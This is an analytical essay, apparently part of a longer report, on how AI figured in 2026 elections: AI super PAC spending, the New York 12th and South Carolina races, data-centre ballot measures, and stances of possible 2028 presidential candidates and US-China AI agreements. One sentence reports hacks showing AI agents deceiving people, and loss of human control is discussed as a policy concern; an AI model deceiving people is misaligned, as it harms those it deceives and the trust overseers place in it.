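The party of Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, won 316 of the 465 seats. A few months earlier she had angered Beijing by suggesting that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. Her victory shows that a quarrel with China need not hurt a leader, but it isn't clear that the quarrel helped her. *The public anxiety behind Sanae Takaichi's landslide win* (Soeya, 2026) argues that voters were anxious about the future and wanted strong leadership more than they supported her agenda. Domestic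 issues such as the cost of living, immigration and political scandals dominated the campaign, according to IRIS's *Japan* (2026).

Britain also got a new prime minister in 2026, but without a general election. Keir Starmer, who had led Labour to victory in 2024, resigned, and Andy Burnham replaced him in July as the party's only candidate. Burnham never had to present a programme to Labour's members or the country, as Tech Policy Press noted beforehand. Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that observers expected him to continue Starmer's pragmatic approach to China.

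Labour still had not passed its promised AI law. In August, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (Ritchie, 2026) argued that keeping the promise would be good politics as well as good policy, because the powerful systems that seemed hypothetical in 2024 now exist. Few British voters had noticed the promise, and they may not get a chance to judge Labour on it until 2029, because Burnham does not have to call a general election before then.

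## The 2026 elections to Congress

Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026, after groups formed to influence AI policy had spent tens of millions of dollars on the campaign. The results relate only indirectly to the choice of a president, but they show how candidates fared when AI companies, or opponents of those companies, got involved in their races.

### Two networks and what they want

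The AI industry's main campaign group is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not give money to candidates). It started in August 2025 and supports light regulation under one national law that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI companies, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. According to The Next Web (2026), the industry argues that 50 sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage.

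The rival network, Public First, started a few months later and wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to an associated nonprofit, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million. Both networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

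Public First's supporters believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic, a concern close to existential risk. Gage classifies two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, separately as "AI populists". Their supporters object to who controls AI more than to the technology itself, and they try to make the industry's money a liability for politicians who benefit from it.

### Counting the money

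Published totals for AI spending differ by tens of millions of dollars, partly because they count different things. Gage's figure of $72.3 million, from a tracker run by Transformer, covers what AI-focused super PACs had reported spending for or against candidates for Congress by 6 November. Stan's figure of $79 million, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White, covers 68 House and Senate seats. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) gives a total of $250 million, but $170.5 million of that came from the cryptocurrency industry.

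The two trackers may include different groups or add new filings at different speeds. For South Carolina's Senate race alone, Gage gives $3.2 million from federal records and $4.8 million from press reports.

The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Adding that to White's $79 million gives about $110 million, but this counts some money twice if those companies bought advertising the network had already reported. Neither tracker's total covers state elections. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) describes how AI groups tried to influence those too. In Texas, a committee backed by Meta spent more than $1.2 million at the state level, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

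The groups raised far more than they spent on candidates. The two biggest said they had raised more than $200 million by July, and CNBC (2026) found that they had spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates by the end of June.

By Gage's count, advocates of safeguards and populist critics spent $44.4 million, while the industry's allies spent $27.9 million. Outside groups of all kinds spent $3.69 billion on the 2026 congressional races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), so AI groups accounted for about 2% of the total.

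### Alex Bores against Micah Lasher

The networks fought hardest over New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where Democrats are so dominant that the June primary effectively chose the next member of Congress. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million, about two-fifths of the two networks' total spending on primaries.

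Bores finished second. The winner, Micah Lasher, was another state legislator who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that this was at the time the only election in the country that both sides of the AI industry had fought over. In his view, Bores's backers wanted to be able to say that they had elected an outspoken champion of AI regulation. Bores lost, but Leading the Future did not get an opponent of regulation either. Bot Mutiny reports that Bores told The Intercept the money spent on the race "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

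Because the two leading candidates took similar positions on AI, the primary was a poor test of whether AI safety wins votes. Someone who wanted strict rules on AI could choose Lasher for his experience and still expect him to vote for them in Congress.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 primary voters care most about AI safety. If one candidate supports safety rules and the other opposes them, nearly all 300 might vote for the first candidate and decide the election. If both candidates support the rules, the 300 have to choose on other grounds and might split evenly. AI matters just as much to voters in the second contest, but no one could tell from the result. Alan Cranston had a similar problem in 1984, when most of his rivals also supported a nuclear freeze.

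The spending is also hard to interpret. The networks spent nearly twice as much for Bores as against him, so his defeat doesn't show that the industry can buy an election. If neither network had spent anything, he might have done better, or he might have done worse because fewer people would have heard of him. Leading the Future also attacked Bores over his past work at Palantir, a software company that has worked for the immigration agency ICE. Voters persuaded by that attack could have been voting on immigration rather than AI.

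### What voters told a canvasser

One volunteer for Bores had spent about 160 hours canvassing for various campaigns since 2020 and had never seen an issue interest voters as much as AI did. About 90% of the voters the volunteer spoke to about AI stayed to discuss it at length. The volunteer told them that humans could lose control of AI, that its developers didn't understand how it worked and that companies were moving too fast.

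A reader of this account objected that voters probably didn't take "losing control" to mean AI itself taking over. Someone who agrees that "we" could lose control may be complaining that companies, governments and employers decide how to use AI while ordinary people have little say, and may never have considered an AI takeover. The reader compared this to UFO enthusiasts who hear that astronomers worry about "the UFO problem" and conclude that astronomers believe in alien spaceships, when the astronomers are worried that so many people believe in them.

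The volunteer replied that the conversations moved on to safety policy, including holding companies accountable for mass damage, but admitted not asking people whether they feared extinction more than unemployment. Another reader had found that people often ask both whether AI will take their job and whether it will take over the world, but take the first question more seriously.

The objection is probably right about many of these voters, since only a third of adults told Quinnipiac that they worried more about AI acting on its own than about people misusing it. But some of the people who talked to the volunteer were presumably in that third.

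The volunteer's account can't show how many votes the issue changed. The volunteer talked mostly to people who had stopped to read a leaflet, in one of the best-educated districts in the country, and was the only judge of how persuasive each conversation was.

### A Democratic landslide

In November, Democrats took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that NBC projected they would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats, their largest total since 1993. Republicans in close races were likely to lose that year regardless of their views on AI. Showing that AI decided a race would require evidence that a candidate did better or worse than the national swing would predict.

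How the two main networks' candidates fared depended heavily on party. This table covers the 13 candidates Gage names and leaves out Leading the Future's other winners, who ran in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been correct for 12 of the 13 candidates. Public First had the better overall record, but it also backed more Democrats. Four of the five Republicans it backed lost despite its support for stronger safeguards. The fifth, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, won, but crypto groups had also spent nearly $13.5 million against his opponent.

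In Florida's 25th District, the two networks backed opposing candidates. Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, a Republican supported by Public First. It is much more likely that voters preferred the Democrat than that they were siding with the industry on AI regulation.

Every candidate the populist groups opposed lost. Tomorrow Together had six targets and Guardrails Alliance had five, but both opposed Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so they had ten targets in all, nine of them Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. A swing against Republicans can't explain the defeat of the only Democrat, Jimmy Gomez, a congressman from Los Angeles, but plenty of local causes could.

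### Safe seats and silent advertisements

Fairshake, the crypto industry's network, was a model for the AI super PACs. Its spokesman told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, but a group can achieve a high win rate by backing candidates who are almost certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

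According to Stan, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, also mostly on safe seats. Five days before the vote, Sledge reported that contested general-election races had received only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending.

Losses by the side with crypto and AI money are also weak evidence that voters cared about technology. On the morning after the election, White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that this side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races with a result. But crypto groups had spent nearly three times as much helping Republicans as helping Democrats, so in a Democratic year they would probably have lost most close races even if no voter had cared about technology.

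Many voters also had no way of knowing that AI was involved. Public First and Leading the Future spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their advertisements largely avoided the subject, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that AI and crypto groups often lost in the Illinois primaries in March, where their advertisements also seldom mentioned the two industries. When an AI group's advertisements are about something else, the election result can show whether they worked but not what voters think of AI.

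### South Carolina

The AI industry did come up in South Carolina's Senate race. Darline Graham, a Republican, took over her late brother Lindsey Graham's Senate seat in July. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her, the most the industry spent on a competitive general-election race. In an August debate, Graham said, "We need to build data centers." Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, a doctor, called her "Data Center Darline" and created a website with that name, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

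A late-October poll of the South Carolina Senate race had the candidates tied at 48%. The Associated Press projected that Annie Andrews had won, according to *Democrat Annie Andrews notches upset win in South Carolina Senate race* (Broderick, 2026). She led by about 51% to 47% with roughly 86% of the expected vote counted, according to Raw Story's *Stunning upset in deep red South Carolina* (2026).

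Trump had won South Carolina by 17.9 points two years earlier (Silverman and Frank, 2026, *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock*), so the margin moved about 22 points towards the Democrats. Most of that shift probably had little to do with the nickname. Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas, Iowa and Texas, which Trump had carried by 13 to 16 points, so the margin moved at least 13 points towards them in each of those states. Lindsey Graham had won the South Carolina seat by only 10.3 points in 2020, which suggests that Trump's margin overstates how safe it was.

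Data centers could still have decided the result. Andrews led by about 4 points and would have lost if slightly more than 2 in every 100 voters had switched to Graham. An effective nickname could account for that many votes, but so could the war in Iran or the cost of health care. Andrews told Rouhandeh that people wanted a senator who would lower costs, end the war, stand up to data centers and special interests, and fix health care.

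If the nickname did decide the election, it worked as an accusation about whose interests Graham served. An outside group's advertisement claimed that data centers were funding her campaign so that they could avoid regulation, and that she would put their needs ahead of voters'.

### The defeated "boosters"

Before the election, Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on votes and public statements. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. It concluded that the lawmakers keenest on AI were the most likely to lose.

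The 87% can't support that conclusion without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. Suppose 200 House Republicans ran again. If 100 of them were boosters, 13% of the boosters lost and only 2% of the others. If 174 were boosters, 7.5% of the boosters lost and 7.7% of the others, so boosters were no more likely to lose. Newsweek's report is compatible with both cases. The average Republican in Congress scored 3.64 on data centers, on the booster side of the scale, so boosters may well have been a large majority of the party.

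The defeated members also tended to hold vulnerable seats. Five of the 13 boosters (Gabe Evans, Mariannette Miller-Meeks, Rob Bresnahan, Ryan Mackenzie and Scott Perry) had won by less than 2 points in 2024, so they would have lost with a modest swing to the Democrats. A fair test would be whether boosters' vote share fell further than that of other Republicans in equally close districts.

Newsweek also counted early. Its total of 15 defeats, including those of 13 boosters, must have missed at least one, because three House Republicans who lost, Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett and Bill Huizenga, are not among the 13.

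Newsweek's Senate figures contain a plainer error. It reported that two of the five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", were boosters, but two of five is 40%. It may have counted Graham as a third, but she had no score because she had not been in Congress long enough, according to Rouhandeh. Of the two boosters it named, only Husted was a sitting senator. Ashley Hinson of Iowa was a House member running for an open Senate seat.

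Husted's defeat doesn't fit the theory neatly either. He had welcomed data centers to Ohio as lieutenant governor, but as a senator he sponsored a bill to stop the cost of connecting them to the grid from raising household bills. His score on data centers was 3.2, lower than the Republican average. His opponent, Sherrod Brown, still ran an advertisement accusing him of giving $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Husted's change of position evidently didn't protect him, although it might have made little difference in such a bad year for Republicans.

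Newsweek found that the two parties' average scores were close on AI safety and three other subjects, and clearly differed only on data centers. Voters could therefore use party as a rough guide to a candidate's position on data centers but not on AI safety. This makes the scorecard even less useful as evidence about existential risk, because voters can't easily reward a position they have to research candidate by candidate.

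### Votes on data centers themselves

Voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, with almost 20 of those votes in Ohio, Gage reports. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures ranged from limits to outright bans. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, placed financial and operational conditions on large operators that wanted tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

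These results are much stronger evidence of public opinion than the defeats of individual Republicans, but like the nuclear freeze referendums of 1982, they are weak evidence of how people choose leaders. The 41 measures also came from places where data centers were controversial enough to reach the ballot, so they probably overstate national opposition.

Opposing data centers at least did not prevent candidates from winning important offices. Democrats with hard-line positions on them won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all states with many data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Democrats also won the governorships of Iowa and Nevada, and a national swing toward the party helped them in all five states.

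Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, Newsweek reported, nearly twice the $79 million that all the AI super PACs spent. Voters who heard about AI during the campaign were therefore more likely to hear about data centers and their electricity costs than about the risk of losing control of AI.

### What each side concluded

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Brad Carson, the head of its nonprofit, said that the network had shown its might. Their account is fair for Leading the Future's competitive races, but it leaves out the defeats of Republicans whom Public First backed. Those defeats suggest that support for regulation did not decide these elections.

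Leading the Future replied that it was committed to working over several elections. Stan reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centers and AI systems "that no one asked for".

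Some Republicans also accepted that the AI issue had hurt them. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Spicer (2026) wrote that the party had lost ground on AI safety and should put Trump's AI accord into law. As Trump's former press secretary, Spicer had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, but his case for changing party policy is more persuasive if Republicans believe the old policy lost them the election. The article therefore isn't neutral evidence about why people voted as they did.

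Journalists mostly attributed AI's influence on the elections to data centers. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that anger over them had helped Democrats win control of Congress. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption" and that data centers seemed to be an example of both, because their builders received tax breaks while voters paid higher bills.

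Huynh's account fits the evidence best. It explains how data centers could influence many people even though only about 3% picked them as their top issue, and why a message about data centers worked alongside Democratic attacks on prices and Trump's conduct. If he is right, the backlash would do little to help a presidential candidate who campaigned on human extinction.

### A candidate who wanted to ban superintelligence

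The Senate race in Michigan had more to do with existential risk than the one in South Carolina. The Democrat, Abdul El-Sayed, wanted to ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. He called AI the most important issue of the election, according to Curi. His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, had about $1 million in support from a group allied with the AI industry but lost.

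El-Sayed showed that a candidate can propose banning superintelligence and still win in Michigan, which Trump carried in 2024. That should reassure a presidential candidate considering the same proposal, since Michigan often helps decide presidential elections. But Democrats already held the seat and were winning in much more Republican states. El-Sayed also tied AI to jobs and affordability, so many of his supporters may have cared little about the ban.

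Two other winners had worked on state AI laws. Scott Wiener, who won a safely Democratic seat in San Francisco, wrote a California law that requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Manny Rutinel, who defeated Evans in Colorado, had sponsored a broad AI law, but it mainly concerned discrimination by automated systems. Neither result shows how much concern about losing control of AI affected the vote.

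Researchers could learn more by comparing El-Sayed's share of the vote with the shares won by Democratic House candidates in the same parts of Michigan. If he did better than they did, his position on AI might be one reason. Researchers would still have to separate its effect from the effects of his other policies and his reputation as one of the party's more left-wing candidates.

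## What politicians' own conduct suggests about voters

People who want to be president commission private polls, test their messages on audiences and can end their careers by misjudging voters. What they say about AI is therefore evidence of what they think voters will reward.

What politicians say is indirect evidence about voters, because other things also shape it. Some politicians sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone. Others may want to please party activists, whose help they need in the primaries, or to avoid offending donors who have invested in AI. A politician may also be responding to a small group that votes on one issue, as Democratic senators did on guns.

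Politicians and their advisers can also be wrong about the public. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional staff in 2016 for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019). Staff often misjudged their constituents' opinions on issues such as gun control and climate change, and those who relied more on business and conservative groups tended to be less accurate.

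A politician's position is better evidence of what voters want when the politician's party and donors would prefer a different one. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for an AI slowdown on 14 September 2026 (Colvin, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*, Associated Press, 2026). Trump opposed a slowdown and a group allied with the AI industry supported Rogers, so Rogers probably thought that voters in his closely divided state wanted one. His opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, had called for a pause three days earlier. Michigan voters who wanted AI companies to slow down could have chosen either man, so El-Sayed's victory is weaker evidence that his position on AI won him votes.

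### Silence in August

For Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, Otterbein and Thompson asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates in August 2026 about Sanders's call to stop building uncontrollable machines. Only one answered directly, and about half did not reply, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed out that she was leading the House bill for a data center moratorium, but declined to comment on halting AI. Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, said companies should develop AI according to the principles in the Pope's encyclical on the subject.

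If these Democrats had thought Sanders's position would clearly win votes, at least one of them would probably have adopted it before a rival did. The moderates among them could have gained by attacking it if they had thought it would clearly lose votes, yet almost nobody criticised him. Their silence suggests they didn't know how voters would react, or didn't want to be the first to find out. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, told Axios that they might be waiting for the midterm results.

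They were much bolder about data centers, on which they had clear polling. Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, had begun to denounce "irresponsible" projects, and JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, had revoked tax breaks for data centers. Both had previously taken the opposite position. Even Carlson, a strategist who wanted the party to be tougher on AI, was thinking mainly about data centers, and worried that Vance might back a moratorium on them before most Democrats did.

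Sanders has been ahead of other politicians before, though. In late 2025 he became the first member of Congress to support a data center moratorium. When journalists asked Democrats about the idea, most rejected it. By August 2026, candidates from both parties were proposing pauses in their own states.

### The rush in September

Less than three weeks after the inquiry, several of the same people were competing to sound alarmed about AI. Pritzker, Khanna and three senators whom Beeton counts as possible candidates (Mark Kelly, Chris Murphy and Chris Van Hollen) all responded within a day to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Newsom announced on 9 September that he had signed two AI safety bills. California's legislature must already have passed them, so Coxon can't have inspired their contents, but he may well have affected how Newsom presented them. On 18 September Newsom also ordered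 officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight and "kill switches" that would let developers shut down their systems. The day before, Shapiro had called for federal rules and outside oversight in a speech.

Newsom's conduct is especially informative because it differs from what he did two years earlier. In September 2024 he vetoed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. He argued that the bill singled out large models and could hold back innovation. He governs the state where the leading American AI companies are based, and he may now think that voters, or at least Democratic primary voters, care more about safety than about the industry's objections. But some of the industry's leaders had also changed their minds by 2026, so he risked less politically by changing his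 position.

Harris made the largest move when she wrote in mid-September that "we must responsibly slow the pace of frontier AI development" and urged Trump to seek a treaty with countries such as China that would limit the speed of development and set common standards for testing. Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI. *You Know The AI Panic Is An Op* (Lyman, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine The Federalist, reports both statements and argues that leading Democrats were repeating shared talking points for political gain. Some coordination is likely, since Barack Obama had urged the party to give AI more attention, but politicians who react to the same news in the same week will sound alike even without coordinating.

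Public opinion can explain little of the change between August and September. Most Americans already thought in May that AI was moving too fast, and the share who expected AI to do them more harm than good was about the same in September as in March. Several other things did change:

- Coxon's post drew 176 million views, so politicians had a large audience for a reply.
- A series of hacks had shown AI agents deceiving people, as Colvin notes, which gave the warnings recent examples.
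- Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for more government oversight, which made it harder to dismiss a worried Democrat as ignorant or hostile to technology.
- Trump called the warnings a "HOAX", and Democrats could use the remark to show how they differed from him.

The Democrats also changed their positions less than the two news reports suggest, because most of them were answering an easier question in September. Otterbein and Thompson had asked about stopping work on uncontrollable machines, while Newsom, Shapiro and Buttigieg called for oversight, which nearly everyone supports. Murphy described the companies as racing to build "a death machine", but he wanted regulation that would let the research continue.

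Politicians considering a presidential run in 2028 also talked about AI danger more than candidates in many local races did. Colvin describes a rally in a highly competitive New York district where the crowd cheered a promise to ban data centers and the candidate did not directly mention the wider risks of AI. Some local candidates feared being targeted by the kind of spending that Alex Bores faced. With the presidential primaries more than a year away, the hopefuls wanted attention from journalists and activists, so their warnings may be better evidence about those groups than about ordinary voters. However, Shapiro and Pritzker were also running for re-election as governor that November, and Khanna and Ocasio-Cortez for their House seats. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator seeking re-election in Georgia, which Trump had won, gave one of the strongest speeches on the subject at a campaign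 rally. Like Rogers, he must at least have thought that it would do him no harm.

### Where the leading possible candidates stand

The Republicans have to decide how far to follow Trump. During a trip to Ireland, he said on 13 September that he did not want to give up the American lead in AI to China, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details. He also told reporters on the trip, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). He later described himself as "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs".

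The Constitution bars Trump from being elected again, so he has less reason than the others to say what voters in 2028 will want to hear. His vice president and secretary of state can't easily contradict him while they work for him, so their statements are weak evidence of what they think voters want. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, is freer to disagree. In December 2025 he proposed an "AI bill of rights" for his state, along with limits on data centers and a ban on government use of Chinese AI tools. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes Republicans as caught between a worried base and a president who has embraced the AI industry.

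The table covers the eight people Stokel-Walker profiles as leading possible candidates. It includes a speech Harris gave in Seoul, reported in The Straits Times' *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026).

| Possible candidate | Dated statements and actions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| JD Vance (Republican) | February 2025: warned European leaders against burdensome AI rules. September 2026: said AI companies' requests for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse" | Stokel-Walker |
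| Marco Rubio (Republican) | January 2025: called China the most dangerous near-equal rival the United States had ever faced | Senate confirmation hearing |
| Ron DeSantis (Republican) | October 2026: among the loudest Republicans on AI regulation by states | Mills and Curi |
| Gavin Newsom (Democrat) | 9 September 2026: signed two AI safety bills. 18 September: ordered faster work on oversight and kill switches | Beeton; Colvin |
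| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | August 2026: led a bill to halt data centers, but her office would not comment on halting AI | Axios |
| Kamala Harris (Democrat) | September 2026: called for a slowdown and a treaty with countries such as China. 14 October: listed AI escaping human control among three existential dangers | Lyman; The Straits Times |
| Pete Buttigieg (Democrat) | 13 September 2026: said AI threatens humanity and called for regulation like that of nuclear energy | Beeton |
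| Jon Ossoff (Democrat) | September 2026: called for inspectors in AI laboratories, new laws and an AI treaty | Colvin |

Of the eight, only Harris asks in these statements for both a slowdown and an agreement that includes China. In October she said she had not decided whether to run. Sanders also supports both and wants to ban superintelligence, but he will be 87 on election day in 2028 and is unlikely to run.

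Vance defends the AI industry, but Stokel-Walker reports that he also suspects the largest companies of wanting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. A voter who distrusts AI companies might like this argument without noticing that it leads to fewer safety rules. Vance also told his Paris audience in 2025 that AI would never replace human beings, a claim that is hard to reconcile with concern about existential risk.

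### How much politicians expect AI to matter

In April 2026 Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to Americans in deciding whom to vote for in the midterms. Only 6% named AI and data centers (7% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans), while 93% named inflation and the cost of living, 74% the economy, 37% health care, and 23% national security and foreign policy, the category closest to relations with China.

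The 6% who expected AI to be a leading issue were staff, not voters. Because the survey ranked issues, it doesn't show whether the other staff thought AI would matter a little or not at all. Later polls of voters suggest the staff were right about AI's rank. They were also predicting an election for Congress, and the survey took place five months before Coxon resigned.

An issue outside the top three can still be worth campaigning on. By early October, one in five advertisements from Democratic candidates and groups mentioned data centers, according to Lehane's *Special Edition* (2026). Advertisements are better evidence than press releases of what Democrats thought would win votes, because they cost campaigns much more.

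A count of unpaid statements shows a similar rise. The research firm Upswing examined nearly 30,000 posts on X from 21 possible Democratic candidates, and 3,868 press releases from the 16 of them who held office, between 1 January and 15 October 2026. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled in the posts and nearly tripled in the releases, where only jobs and the economy came up more often. But Mills and Curi report that the mentions in the releases were concentrated on data centers and on banning phones in schools, so a politician could add many mentions to the total without ever referring to a loss of human control. Upswing did the count for Reset Tech, a group that campaigns for technology regulation and benefits if politicians believe that their rivals are already talking about it.

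Several people now predict that AI will dominate the next presidential election, and most have some stake in the prediction. Chris Lehane, head of global affairs at OpenAI, wrote the day after the midterms that AI was already the "number-one issue" of 2028. He argues that opposition alone will not be enough and that candidates should offer an optimistic plan for AI, which would suit his company. His evidence includes a poll in which 65% of voters said AI would be important to their choices in 2026, but he does not say whether they ranked it against other issues. In OpenAI's own pre-election survey, where voters had to choose among issues, data centers came near the bottom.

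Bores, who told Colvin that the salience of AI had "climbed dramatically", runs a group that wants Democrats to take up the issue. Stokel-Walker's guide is part of "2028: The AI Election", a series in Transformer, a publication about AI. Beeton, who writes for a liberal newsletter, expects AI to be a threshold issue in the Democratic primary.

People who disagree about regulation therefore agree that AI will dominate the election. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because an AI company and its critics both gain when politicians treat AI as important. The forecast may still be right, since AI could change a great deal in two years, and the staff who thought little of the issue in April did not foresee what happened in September. But it could come true because of jobs, electricity bills or chatbots for children, with existential risk as a minor theme. Lehane admits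 that nobody knows which AI issue voters will care about.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump's objection that China would gain from a slowdown applies mainly to a limit on American companies alone. He had several chances in 2026 to seek a limit on both countries. He met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and the two are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

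At their summit in Washington, the US and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, to open a channel for handling serious incidents, and to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House didn't explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Both governments confirmed the arrangement, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Analysts told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but that competition made substantial cooperation unlikely soon.

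Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China would share methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he sometimes mentioned only "major" military actions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

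At the same meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

The 17 Democratic senators who wrote to Trump in September got part of what they asked for, since the military agreement goes some way towards human control over autonomous systems. The dialogue could lead to common standards for testing. But none of the announced results limits how powerful an AI system either country may develop, provides for inspections, or commits anyone to a pause. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it would not make one less likely, whereas slower development might.

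These agreements still matter for the next election because the Republican nominee will be able to cite them. Vance could tell worried voters that his administration had opened a hotline to Beijing and kept humans in charge of weapons, while still opposing any limit on American companies. Reagan similarly reassured voters in 1984 without accepting a nuclear freeze.

### The choice voters can see

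Voters can already see a difference between the parties on whether AI is dangerous enough to need much stronger federal rules. Trump has called the warnings a hoax, and Vance distrusts the companies that ask for regulation. Four of the five Democrats in the table have publicly called for more safeguards. Many voters have yet to connect this difference with a party they trust, since the largest group in recent polls trusts neither party on AI.

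Support for an AI slowdown is harder for voters to see. If Harris runs, Democratic primary voters can choose a candidate who has asked for one, and Khanna would offer a similar policy, a ban on self-improving AI. If neither runs, the main candidates could all promise oversight and kill switches, much as most candidates for the 1984 Democratic nomination supported a nuclear freeze, and voters who want slower development would have to guess which of them were sincere. None of the three leading Republicans offers a slowdown. DeSantis comes closest to a Republican alternative on AI, but Florida rules on chatbots and data centers would not slow the training of more powerful systems in California.

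American voters hardly have a visible choice on China yet. No leading possible candidate has made US-China cooperation on AI a main theme. Harris made her fullest case for it at a research institute in Seoul, to an audience with few American voters. Ossoff called for a treaty at a rally without naming China, and Shapiro spoke of international "leadership and collaboration". Perhaps they avoid naming China because most Americans distrust its government, or perhaps they have not worked out a policy. Since Trump already talks to Xi about AI, a Democrat who promises only to talk will sound much like him. Voters would see a difference if a candidate promised them a limit on both countries' most powerful AI systems, with inspectors to enforce it, and a rival opposed it.
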